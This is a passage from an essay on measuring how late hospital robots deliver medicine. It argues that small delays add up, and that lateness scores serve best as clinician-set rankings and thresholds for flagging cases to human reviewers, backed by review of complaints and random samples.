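Another argument against treating small delays as harmless is that they add up. If a hospital makes sixty changes to its robots' software, and each adds a minute to the same patient's wait, the patient waits an hour longer, but a rule that counts each one-minute delay as zero would count each change as harmless.

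### A more modest use

A lateness score can be useful without measuring wrongness. A robot choosing between two routes to the same patient usually only needs to rank the delays, and for most medicines the ranking is clear. When it must choose between patients, the weights can express a policy that clinicians have agreed on and can revise. If they later find that patients in pain are waiting too long, they can change the weights without claiming to have discovered a new moral fact.

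A score can also pick out cases for a person to review, and an ordinal scale is enough for this. If a ward flags every urgent dose more than five minutes late, it will flag the same cases whether it counts minutes or their squares, provided it converts the threshold too. The reviewer can then find out whether anyone warned the patient, why the robot was late and whether somebody could have prevented the delay.

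The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Flagging a patient who had agreed to wait wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time. But if nobody answers a frightened patient's questions and her dose comes two minutes late, the delay falls below the threshold and the reviewer never hears about her. So the ward would also have to review complaints and a random sample of the deliveries it didn't flag, including some that were on time.
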